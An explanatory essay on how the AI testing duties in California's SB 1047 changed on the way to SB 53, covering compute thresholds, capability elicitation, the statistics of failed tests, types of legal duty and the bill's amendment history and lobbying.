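# How AI testing duties changed from California's SB 1047 to SB 53

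## What the two bills regulate and how a law can require testing

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills about the risk that the most powerful artificial intelligence models could contribute to a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, passed the legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is its much narrower successor. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

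Both bills concern unusually large harms. In the spring of 2024, SB 1047's list included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. SB 53's threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Under both bills, developers choose the tests, run them and interpret the results, and the state does not write a test that models must pass. Legislators and companies fought over what a developer had to be able to conclude from its tests, and over who outside the company could check those conclusions.

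### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. That is a moving target, and a company needs to know whether a law covers it, preferably before it spends the money. So both bills use a proxy, training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while producing the model. The line sits at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. This is a running total, like the mileage on a car. (ABC News, in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave it as a rate per second, which is a different quantity.)

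Under the enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of possible uses. The computing power used for later fine-tuning (further training on new data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) also counts toward the threshold, so a developer cannot stay under it by treating each round of training as a separate model.

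In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips. He assumed that a well-run training job gets about 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip. At that rate, 10^26 operations take roughly 35 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 10,000 chips. This costs $69 million at $2 per chip-hour, and Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $104 million. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, which costs about $10 million to reach by the same arithmetic.

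The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more computation than that (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to include results from red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. The order set this threshold only until the Commerce Department could replace it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Wiener had introduced SB 53 two weeks earlier, and the enacted law still uses the threshold.

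Wiener also gave his own reasons, which appear in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing that April. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute. The largest models of the time had used only about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so the search for such capabilities should start with models ten times larger. He conceded that performance on any individual task is less predictable. Building a weapon or breaking into a power grid is an individual task, so a regulator can use compute to decide when to start testing but not to predict what the tests will find.

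A coalition of industry associations opposing SB 1047, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, told the committee that the compute threshold would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's nonprofit research division, argued that compute thresholds had no clear scientific support as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told ABC News that the number was imperfect but the best measure available. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, takes a similar view and treats compute as a trigger for further scrutiny.

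The prediction that the compute threshold would become obsolete was about half right. When SB 1047 reached the governor in 2024, no publicly available model exceeded the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. The first model in its data above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The threshold did not become obsolete within a year, but if the projection holds, it will cover a large number of models by the end of the decade.

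Drafters partly addressed the falling cost of compute by adding a cost test to later versions of SB 1047, which covered a model only if its training exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million. By Clark's figures, training at the compute threshold cost about $100 million in 2024. As chips get cheaper, more runs can pass that threshold for less than $100 million, and the cost test would have exempted them. SB 53 has no cost test and instead bases duties on the company's size. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, together with their affiliates, carry the heavier duties. Smaller frontier developers must file only a basic report on each model and reports of serious incidents.

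The bills also differ in who may change the definition of what they cover. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, in its text from the end of the 2024 session, would have had a state agency update the definition by regulation, starting by 2027. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can recommend changes, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

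### What a capability test measures

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks. Testers build a small private network, leave one known flaw in a server, and put a file behind it. They give the model a command line, instruct it to fetch the file, and stop the run after an hour. They repeat this 20 times and count the runs in which the model got the file, which might be 0 out of 20.

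That count depends heavily on how hard the testers tried. The model may have refused because it was trained to turn down hacking requests, or it may have lacked a scanning program that any real intruder would have. Elicitation means removing such obstacles by rewriting the instructions, supplying tools, allowing more time, or fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing. Suppose the testers spend two weeks on this and the same model then gets the file in 7 runs out of 20. The weights may have barely changed, so the earlier zero was mostly a result of the test setup.

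This is why a failure is weaker evidence than a success. Retrieving seven files proves that the model can do this task, at least on a toy network that nobody was defending. If it retrieves none, either it cannot do the task or nobody has yet found how to get it to do so.

Chance can also hide a model's ability during testing. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, it fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all 20 runs about 12% of the time. Zero successes in 20 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of nearly 14%. After release, users will make far more than 20 attempts, and at a success rate of 1%, a thousand attempts are almost certain to include a success. More test runs reduce this statistical uncertainty, but they don't improve elicitation, because a model tested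 without the scanning program lacks it in every run.

The early version of SB 1047 made developers fully responsible for this problem. The Senate committee's analysis shows that a hazardous capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. To rule out such a capability, a developer had to consider how other people might later elicit it using methods the developer had not tried.

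### Four duties, and how a developer breaks each one

Suppose the developer with the result of 0 out of 20 releases the model. Six months later, a criminal group connects the model to better tools and uses it to shut down a hospital network. Whether the developer has broken the law depends on the kind of duty the law imposed.

A statute can require the developer to reach a stated conclusion about safety. An early version of SB 1047, from March 2024, came close to this. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, and certify that determination to a new state office under penalty of perjury. If it could not exclude the capability, it had to adopt a set of safeguards and test again after training. A developer breaches such a duty by certifying the conclusion without adequate grounds, and commits perjury if it knows the certificate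 is false. Being wrong is not automatically a breach. The March text excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it in time and stopped operating the model, but it did not excuse an unreasonable determination. The hospital case would therefore depend on whether 20 failed runs, without the tools a real intruder would use, were a reasonable basis for ruling out the danger.

A duty to *take reasonable care* governs the developer's conduct and doesn't require it to certify anything about the model. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code already imposes a version of this duty by making people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The developer breaks the duty if a reasonable developer in its position would have done more. If adding the scanning program would have taken an afternoon, the developer probably loses. If the criminals used a technique that nobody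 had thought of, it may well win, even though its belief about the model was false. The drawback is that nobody knows quite what the duty requires until a court rules, and in ordinary negligence law there is no case until somebody gets hurt, though a statute can let the state sue earlier.

A duty to *run and record tests* is far easier to enforce. A developer breaks it by skipping the test or failing to keep the record, whether or not the model is dangerous. The developer in the example complied on the day it filed its result. The weakness is that even minimal tests count. Drafters can address this by requiring "sufficient" testing, as SB 1047 did when it called for capability testing sufficient to decide whether the safety determination was possible. But then someone has to judge what is sufficient, and much of the uncertainty about reasonable care returns.

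Finally, a statute can require the developer to *disclose what it did*. Suppose the developer publicly states that it ran 20 attempts with no extra tools and the model failed them all. It has complied in full, whether or not the model later causes harm. It would break the duty by publishing nothing, or by describing those 20 attempts as exhaustive expert testing. SB 53 is mostly a law of this kind. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, along with summaries of their assessments for each new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about either, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the last days before passage, states plainly that the bill prescribes no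 particular standards for the disclosures.

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure in one way, by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework promises tests with tools and fine-tuning, a developer that does only 20 runs without either is in violation. A developer whose framework promises very little has few obligations under this requirement.

### How a California bill changes on its way to the governor

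California's legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. A bill starts in its author's house and goes first to policy committees, which cover its subject, and then to the Appropriations Committee if it would cost the state money. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, a committee can pass the bill, pass it with amendments, vote it down, or place it in the "suspense file" for a later decision. Both of Wiener's bills spent time in the suspense file in each house. The author can also offer amendments directly, and each round of amendments produces a new printed version. The full house then votes, and most bills need 21 votes to pass the Senate and 41 to pass the Assembly. The other house then repeats the procedure. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes in a concurrence vote.

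The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned. *How a Bill Becomes Law* (Micheli, 2023) gives the normal deadline as 12 days, or 30 for the several hundred bills that arrive at the end of a session. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house within 60 days, according to the California State Assembly. That means 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 received 30 votes in its last Senate vote but only 48 in the Assembly, and its veto was not overridden.

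The dates below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) for SB 1047 and from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) for SB 53. Amendment dates are those of the printed versions, which can come a few days after the decision. For example, the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted for SB 1047's best-known amendments on 15 August 2024, but the amended text is dated 19 August.

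| Step | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 |
| Amended in the Senate | 20 March, 8 April, 16 April, 30 April, 16 May 2024 | 27 February, 27 March, 23 May 2025 |
| Passed the Senate | 21 May 2024 (32–1) | 28 May 2025 (37–0) |
| Amended in the Assembly | 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August, 22 August 2024 | 8 July, 17 July, 2 September, 5 September 2025 |
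| Passed the Assembly | 28 August 2024 (48–16) | 12 September 2025 (59–7) |
| Senate concurrence | 29 August 2024 (30–9) | 13 September 2025 (29–8) |
| Sent to the governor | 9 September 2024 | 23 September 2025 |
| Governor's decision | Veto, 29 September 2024 | Signature, 29 September 2025 |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 |

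## February to May 2024: the duty to determine that a model is safe

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Most of the bill depended on whether a developer could rule out that its model was dangerous. If it could, it made what the bill called a positive safety determination, and then had to give the state little more than a sworn certificate and reports of any safety incidents. Otherwise, it had many more duties.

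The definition comes from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as Wiener introduced it. The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, while allowing for a reasonable margin for safety and for post-training modifications. The word "reasonably" allowed for some doubt, but the rest of the definition removed much of that allowance. A model that came close to having a hazardous capability failed, though the bill did not quantify "close". Because post-training modifications include removing safeguards, a developer could not clear a model by training it to refuse requests about weapons.

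The bill also covered a wide range of harms, including mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage, and $500 million in damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a human did them, as well as other threats of comparable severity. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, so directions that anyone can find in a library did not count. But the comparison was with a world without any covered models, so a developer could not excuse its own model because a competitor's covered model already gave the same help.

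### Before training

The developer first had to decide whether it could make the determination before training, when there was no model to test. It had to consider all "covered guidance", which meant industry best practices, standards that academic or nonprofit experts generally recognized, the work of standard-setting bodies, and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards agency) and the proposed Frontier Model Division.

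The bill described only one way to reach a positive answer at this stage. The developer could clear its planned model if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already cleared, or than a smaller, non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". If one company had tested and cleared a large model, a second company planning a weaker one could forecast its scores from the training compute and clear it before training started, without running any tests for weapons or hacking. Only the companies with the strongest models would have to justify clearing them without such a comparison.

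A model can do badly on common benchmarks and still be unusually good at biology, and the February wording did not account for this. The 8 April text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), adds a second condition that the new model must have no greater general capability than the one it is compared with. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, since Wiener had conceded that performance on any individual task is hard to predict. The shortcut also let mistakes spread, because if the first company had wrongly cleared its model, every company with a weaker model could rely on that mistake.

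A developer that determined that its model was safe had to send the Frontier Model Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its conclusion. It could then start training, and the division could not approve or refuse the certificate.

Companies at the frontier would mostly have taken the other route. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination before training, and they pointed out that the bill let such developers train anyway, which disposed of the industry coalition's charge that it put them in a catch-22. But a developer without a determination had a good deal to do first:

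- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by attackers with the skill and money of a state intelligence service;
- be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control;
- implement all the covered guidance;
- write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, and audit how well employees followed it;
- send the protocol to the Frontier Model Division, review it every year, and send any revision within ten business days.

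The developer also could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. The developer made that judgment first, and the attorney general could challenge it in court.

### Tests that the developer named in advance

The protocol had to identify "specific tests and test results" that would be enough to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with the same margin for safety and the same allowance for later modifications as in the determination. Since the developer had to write the protocol before training, it had to decide what counted as passing before it saw any results. Medical researchers register the goals of a drug trial in advance for much the same reason, because it is harder to call a disappointing result a success when success has already been defined.

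The bill also required the protocol to explain how the tests used fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts trying to bring out the dangerous abilities, how they allowed for modifications that other people might make later, and how they built in the margin for safety. In April, Wiener added a requirement that the developer explain how its tests dealt with the possibility that someone would produce a hazardous capability by using the model to modify itself or to create another covered model.

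Finally, the protocol had to contain enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests. This would have let an outside scientist spot a weak test by reading the protocol, for instance one that gave the model no tools. But repeating the test would have required access to the model, and the bill gave outsiders no right to it. The bill also did not require developers to publish the protocol, and the public would have seen only the Frontier Model Division's summaries of developers' annual reports.

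In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, the Future of Life Institute objected that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The February bill called for outside audits only "as appropriate". The institute wanted the bill either to let the division audit developers or to require them to hire certified auditors. The committee's staff agreed that independent audits might be critical.

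The developer could also revise its protocol, as long as the protocol described how it could be revised. The bill didn't stop the developer from loosening a pass mark after a bad result, but the developer would have had to send the division the new version, so anyone comparing the two versions could have seen the change.

### After training

After training, a developer that had not yet determined that its model was safe had to run capability tests "sufficient to determine" whether it could now do so. If it made the determination, it had to send the division a certificate giving the basis for its conclusion, the specific method and the results. The certificate was due within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after release, so the state might not see the test results until a month after the public began using the model.

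If testing did not show that the model was safe, the developer could still release it, but first had to adopt reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using the hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms, or from building a modified version that did so. The developer also had to set reasonable requirements for companies that built on the model and, as far as reasonably possible, make sure that investigators could trace harmful actions to the model and to the user responsible. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

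This route suited a company that kept the model on its own servers, where it could screen requests and cut off users. A company that wanted to publish its model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) would have found the conditions much harder to meet, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. A positive determination was probably that company's only realistic way to release the model.

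The developer then had to certify each year that it was complying and describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, the test results, and the risk that its own protocol would fail to prevent harm. All developers of covered models, whether or not they had made a determination, had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue over violations. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

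### When a mistaken determination broke the law

Under the February text, the consequences for a developer that wrongly determined that its model was safe depended on whether the determination was unreasonable. It was unreasonable if the developer reached the wrong conclusion because it had failed to take account of foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its tests. A developer that relied on an unreasonable determination still owed all the duties it thought it had avoided.

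The bill treated a weakness as "foreseeable" if, by the time of release, it had already been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the federal AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division, or a testing organization that the Institute or the Division cited. This gave developers a reason to follow the science closely. But the bill did not require anyone to have published the weakness, so a court could in principle have held a developer responsible for one that a competitor had found and kept secret.

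By 20 March, Wiener had added protection for good-faith errors. A developer that made one would count as complying if it reported the error to the division within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties for models without a determination. The deadline did not depend on when the developer found the error, so a developer that learned of it only from an attack six months after release, as in the earlier hospital example, would have been too late.

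The rule also excused the developer only under the subdivision on determinations before training. A developer that tested the finished model and mistakenly determined that it was safe had a much weaker claim to this protection.

The committee's staff noticed that the good-faith rule and the ban on relying on unreasonable determinations might conflict, since a developer can be honest but careless. The 16 April amendments settled this in the developer's favor by providing that a determination was not unreasonable if it came from a good-faith error that the developer had reported in time.

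### A biological-weapons test with an ambiguous result

Suppose a developer trains a model well above the compute threshold. It has no stronger model to compare this one with, so it makes no determination before training and writes a protocol. The protocol's one experiment on biological weapons uses 40 volunteers with some training in biology, split at random into two groups of 20. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the model, which outside experts have fine-tuned so that it no longer refuses. Each volunteer writes a plan for producing a dangerous pathogen, and specialists judge whether the plan would work. Under the protocol, the model is cleared if the difference between the groups' results is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it.

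Two of the 20 volunteers in the internet group write a workable plan, compared with 5 of the 20 in the model group. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in the model group's favor would occur by chance about one time in five. The difference is not statistically significant, so the developer has met its own pass mark. But the result is also consistent with a large effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of volunteers who write a workable plan runs from a drop of about 9 percentage points with the model to a rise of about 38.

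Under the spring 2024 text, the developer would have had trouble defending a positive safety determination. It had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability with a safety margin, and an experiment that cannot rule out a 38-point increase does not do that. The protocol also had to name results that were *sufficient* to exclude the capability. Its pass mark did not meet that requirement, because with groups this small, even a fairly large effect will often fail to reach statistical significance.

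The developer could argue that a written plan is still far from mass casualties, and that growing and spreading a pathogen takes laboratory skill that the experiment did not measure. This is a good reason to doubt that the model is hazardous, but a much weaker reason to think that the developer has excluded the possibility, because the experiment also did not measure how much the model would help someone in the laboratory.

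Certifying the model anyway would have been unreasonable if NIST or another developer had already warned that groups of 20 were too small for this kind of experiment, because the weakness would have been foreseeable. The developer would then have owed all the duties of a developer without a determination, and the attorney general could have sued over those it had skipped. Perjury would have required more than an unreasonable determination. A developer that honestly reported both counts but drew the wrong conclusion would not have committed perjury, but one that knowingly reported 2 successes in the model group when there were 5 might well have.

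It would have been safer for the developer to make no claim. It could then recruit more volunteers and test again, or it could keep the weights private, block dangerous biology requests, monitor its users and release the model under those safeguards, though it would still have had to conclude that no unreasonable risk remained. The ambiguous result alone would therefore not have kept the model off the market, but it would have left the developer with the full set of duties, because under this text any doubt remaining after the tests counted against the developer.

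### Wiener's reasons and the early objections

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 April. Wiener defended the testing duty by arguing that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models without testing for them. He also argued that the duties followed what leading companies already did, and that California had to act because Congress probably would not.

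There was good evidence that the companies already tested their models. The committee's analysis quotes the commitments that seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made at the White House in July 2023, which included internal and external security testing before release. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Senate that the company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. But none of the companies had committed to concluding from its tests that a dangerous capability was absent, which was the new and difficult part of Wiener's bill.

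Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable". It argued that the bill made developers guard against every conceivable harm, including harm caused by others who later built on the model, and dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction". The committee's staff sided with Wiener on the dangers, citing warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, prominent AI researchers who both backed the bill.

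The staff were more receptive to objections about workability. The industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to incorporate all covered guidance when nobody yet knew what would count as a best practice or a standard-setting organization. It wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its own standards. Wiener replied that he had left the definition open on purpose because the field would keep changing. The staff called the language "arguably overly vague" and noted that many of the bill's definitions relied on reasonableness. Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

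The Future of Life Institute also said that developers would find the $500 million damage threshold "extremely challenging to practically assess" in early tests. This seems right. A test on a practice network can show that a model is able to break in, but it can hardly show whether the same attack on a real power grid would cause $400 million in damage, below the threshold, or $600 million, above it. The institute proposed dropping the threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, which would have made the tests easier to interpret and the law stricter. The threshold was still in the 16 April text.

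The committee passed the bill 9 to 0, with its two Republicans not voting, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). Three days later, CalChamber (2024), the Chamber of Commerce's news service, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and said developers would have to make a positive safety determination before starting training.

### From "shall" to "may"

Wiener's amendment of 16 April made this reading much harder to sustain. In the California Legislature's marked-up text of that date, the old wording is that a developer "shall determine" whether it can make a positive safety determination, and the new wording is that a developer "may determine" whether its model qualifies for a limited duty exemption. The test for the exemption was almost word for word the old one, with the same margin for safety and the same allowance for post-training modifications.

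The change had little legal effect. Before it, a developer would have broken the law by training a model without first considering whether it could determine that the model was safe. Afterward, a developer could skip that question and accept the full set of duties. But a developer that had considered the question and answered "no" already had those duties. The new name was more accurate, because the determination had always exempted developers from the other requirements.

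The word "may" made it optional for a developer to conclude that its model qualified for an exemption, but testing after training stayed compulsory. The bill still provided that a developer without an exemption "shall perform" capability tests sufficient to decide whether the model qualified for one. (The drafters left the old term "positive safety determination" in this provision, although they had deleted its definition.) More importantly, a developer that never meant to claim the exemption still had to write a protocol naming tests and results sufficient to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. If no such tests existed, the developer could not fully comply even by declining the exemption.

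The amendments were tougher on developers in one respect. The February bill had expressly attached the penalty of perjury only to the certificate before training. The committee's staff suggested extending it to the later certificates, and Wiener did so on 16 April. A developer that declined the exemption would now have to swear every year that it was complying. In the biological-weapons case, the cautious developer would have avoided swearing that its model was safe, but would still have had to swear to its safeguards and test results.

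The other changes both loosened and tightened the bill. Wiener shortened the list of covered guidance, dropping the standards that academic and nonprofit experts recognized, and limited it to guidance relevant to hazardous capabilities. He also added a general duty to take any other measures reasonably necessary to prevent or manage those capabilities. The amended bill said the attorney general "may" sue on finding a violation, where the February text said "shall" sue on reasonable cause.

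Wiener went through the amendments on 23 April before the Senate Governmental Organization Committee. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), he mentions the clearer definition of guidance, the fix for good-faith errors, and a new power for the Frontier Model Division to help developers work out whether a model qualified for the exemption. He did not list the renaming as a change or explain it. The most likely reason for the renaming is that he wanted to end the argument over whether developers needed a positive answer before training.

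The Chamber of Commerce was not satisfied. Its representative, Ben Golombek, told the committee that the requirements were vague and impractical, "if not technically infeasible". He cited the positive safety determination as one of the terms at fault, although Wiener had removed it a week earlier. He also objected that developers would be liable even when outsiders broke through a model's safeguards. Wiener answered, "We're not asking for perfection." He added that some people had wanted the state to license models or approve them before release, and that he had left this out.

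Wiener was right that the bill did not demand certainty, since nearly every duty in it included the word "reasonable". But Golombek's complaint about vagueness was still fair, because no agency had yet said how large the margin for safety should be or which test results would be enough. A company would have had to swear to its own answer before any guidance existed.

Scott Wilk, the committee's Republican vice chair, had been one of the two senators who did not vote in April's first hearing. He said he had abstained because "a lot of this is over our heads". He had since been reading about AI and now promised his vote because he would rather err on the side of safety than innovation.

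The bill was amended twice more before it left the Senate. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary For 4/30/2024* (2024) records the first amendments as Wiener's own, made while the bill was before the Appropriations Committee. That committee passed the bill with further amendments on 16 May by 5 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The central test remained after both rounds. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* describes the bill as the full Senate passed it on 21 May. In that version, developers "may determine" whether a model is exempt and must "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. In June, a California Assembly committee proposed eliminating the exemption.

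## June and July 2024: from excluding danger to giving reasonable assurance

By the start of June 2024, SB 1047 had passed the Senate and was awaiting its first committee hearing in the Assembly. A developer could still avoid most of the bill's duties through the limited duty exemption if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. On 5 June, Wiener amended the exemption to require the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have such a capability and would not come close to having one, according to the text reproduced by the legislative tracking site LegiPlex. The amendment kept the safety margin and the allowance for post-training modifications. Wiener made the same change to the rules for the safety and security protocol, so even developers not seeking the exemption had to name tests and results that would give reasonable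 assurance.

He also added a definition: reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This looks like a direct reply to the industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. In a letter of 8 May, the coalition had objected that developers would have to swear to a degree of certainty that was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The letter was published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association that signed it. In *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the June amendments as a whole as a response to industry's concerns, and adds that Governor Newsom had warned in a speech the week before against overregulating AI.

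### Whether the new phrase asked for less

Taken literally, excluding a possibility is harder than giving an assurance. An unlikely thing is still possible, so a strict judge could have ruled that a model failed the old standard if there was any serious doubt about it. The new definition rules out that reading. But Wiener had always said he was not asking for perfection. If the old text already meant what he thought it meant, the amendment changed very little.

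The definition also did not require full certainty, but it set no minimum level of confidence. The bill did not settle whether a developer had done enough if it was 95% sure that its model could not help anyone build a weapon, or if it was only 70% sure.

The earlier biological-weapons experiment illustrates the difference. With 20 volunteers in each group, its result was consistent with a rise of 38 percentage points in the share who wrote a workable plan. That is too uncertain to give reasonable assurance, so the developer fails under both wordings. If the developer repeated the experiment with 200 volunteers in each group, and 20 succeeded with the internet alone and 22 with the model, the 95% confidence interval would run from a drop of about 5 points to a rise of about 7. A critic could still say under the old wording that the developer had not excluded a 7-point rise. The developer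 would have a respectable case under the new wording, though it would have to explain why a 7-point rise fell within the safety margin.

Other fields had used the term "reasonable assurance" for decades. Auditors give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, which International Standard on Auditing 200 describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance. They also offer a weaker grade, limited assurance, after a less thorough review. Makers of the riskiest medical devices must give the US Food and Drug Administration reasonable assurance that the devices are safe and effective, and the agency weighs their probable benefits against their probable risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public.

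"Reasonable assurance" suggests a fairly demanding standard. It works in fields such as auditing because someone independent of the company makes the judgment, using long-established rules about evidence. Auditors have professional standards for how to sample invoices and when to investigate further. In 2024, AI developers had no comparable standards for how many volunteers or how much fine-tuning a test needed, and under the June text they were giving the assurance about their own products.

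Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, went through the amendments clause by clause in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Despite the title, he considered the change to reasonable assurance a clarification, because the bill now definitely used that standard "as understood in other law". He was dismayed by the new $100 million cost test, together with the deletion of a clause that had covered models trained below the compute threshold if they would perform as well as a 2024 model above it. He expected that as chips got cheaper, increasingly strong models would fall outside the bill.

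A less conspicuous edit may have lowered the bar more than the new phrase did. Until June, a capability was hazardous if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The 5 June text changed the baseline to a world where people already had every covered model that qualified for the exemption, so help from those models would no longer count against a new one. Mowshowitz welcomed this because he thought the old comparison could have become absurd as models improved. But under the new one, each exempt model would have raised the baseline for the next, so a series of small improvements, none of them significant alone, could in principle have led to a dangerous model that still qualified. This never mattered in practice, because an Assembly committee removed the whole definition two weeks later.

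### The catch-22 argument

The Chamber of Commerce's most effective objection was about timing. In its letter of 26 March, the coalition led by CalChamber (2024) argued that the bill required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it, which they could not do without training the model and testing it. The coalition said this put companies in a "perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models at all.

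This criticism is weak against SB 1047, because the bill never made a positive answer a condition of training. Even in March, a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability was free to train under the full set of duties. The 5 June text still puts testing after training, where the coalition said it needed to be. A developer without the exemption sets up its safeguards and protocol, trains the model, and then tests it to find out whether it qualifies after all.

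It wasn't even true that nobody could judge a model before training, since companies behind the frontier had the shortcut for weaker models.

The coalition seemed to drop the catch-22 argument for a while, and its May letter does not mention it. In that letter, the coalition complained that the switch to an optional exemption was "a distinction without a difference", because a developer without the exemption had the same duties as one that had been unable to make the old determination. That is correct, and it is also a good answer to the catch-22, since those duties applied to a developer that was going ahead with training. By June the coalition was making the catch-22 argument again, with the new terms in place of the old ones.

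The text supports a narrower version of the complaint. A developer without an exemption still had to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms remained, and it had to judge this before the model existed. It could base that judgment mainly on its safeguards, for example by showing that the weights would be hard to steal and that it would screen every user. But it still had to forecast the risk and commit to pass marks for its tests before it knew what kind of model it was dealing with, which was a real difficulty, though far from a ban on training.

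The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* went further than the Chamber. It claimed that the exemption would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, although no version of the test required a guarantee.

### The Assembly committee abolishes the exemption

The Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee took up the bill on 18 June. Senate staff had rejected the catch-22 argument in April, but the committee's staff accepted it. Their analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) quotes at length the Chamber's claim that developers were in an "impossible position" because they had to assess a model "before it exists". The passage does not mention that the exemption was optional, or that the bill provided for testing after training.

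Staff proposed to abolish the exemption and apply the bill's duties to every covered model, a remedy the Chamber is unlikely to have wanted. Their second reason was that the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain compute threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

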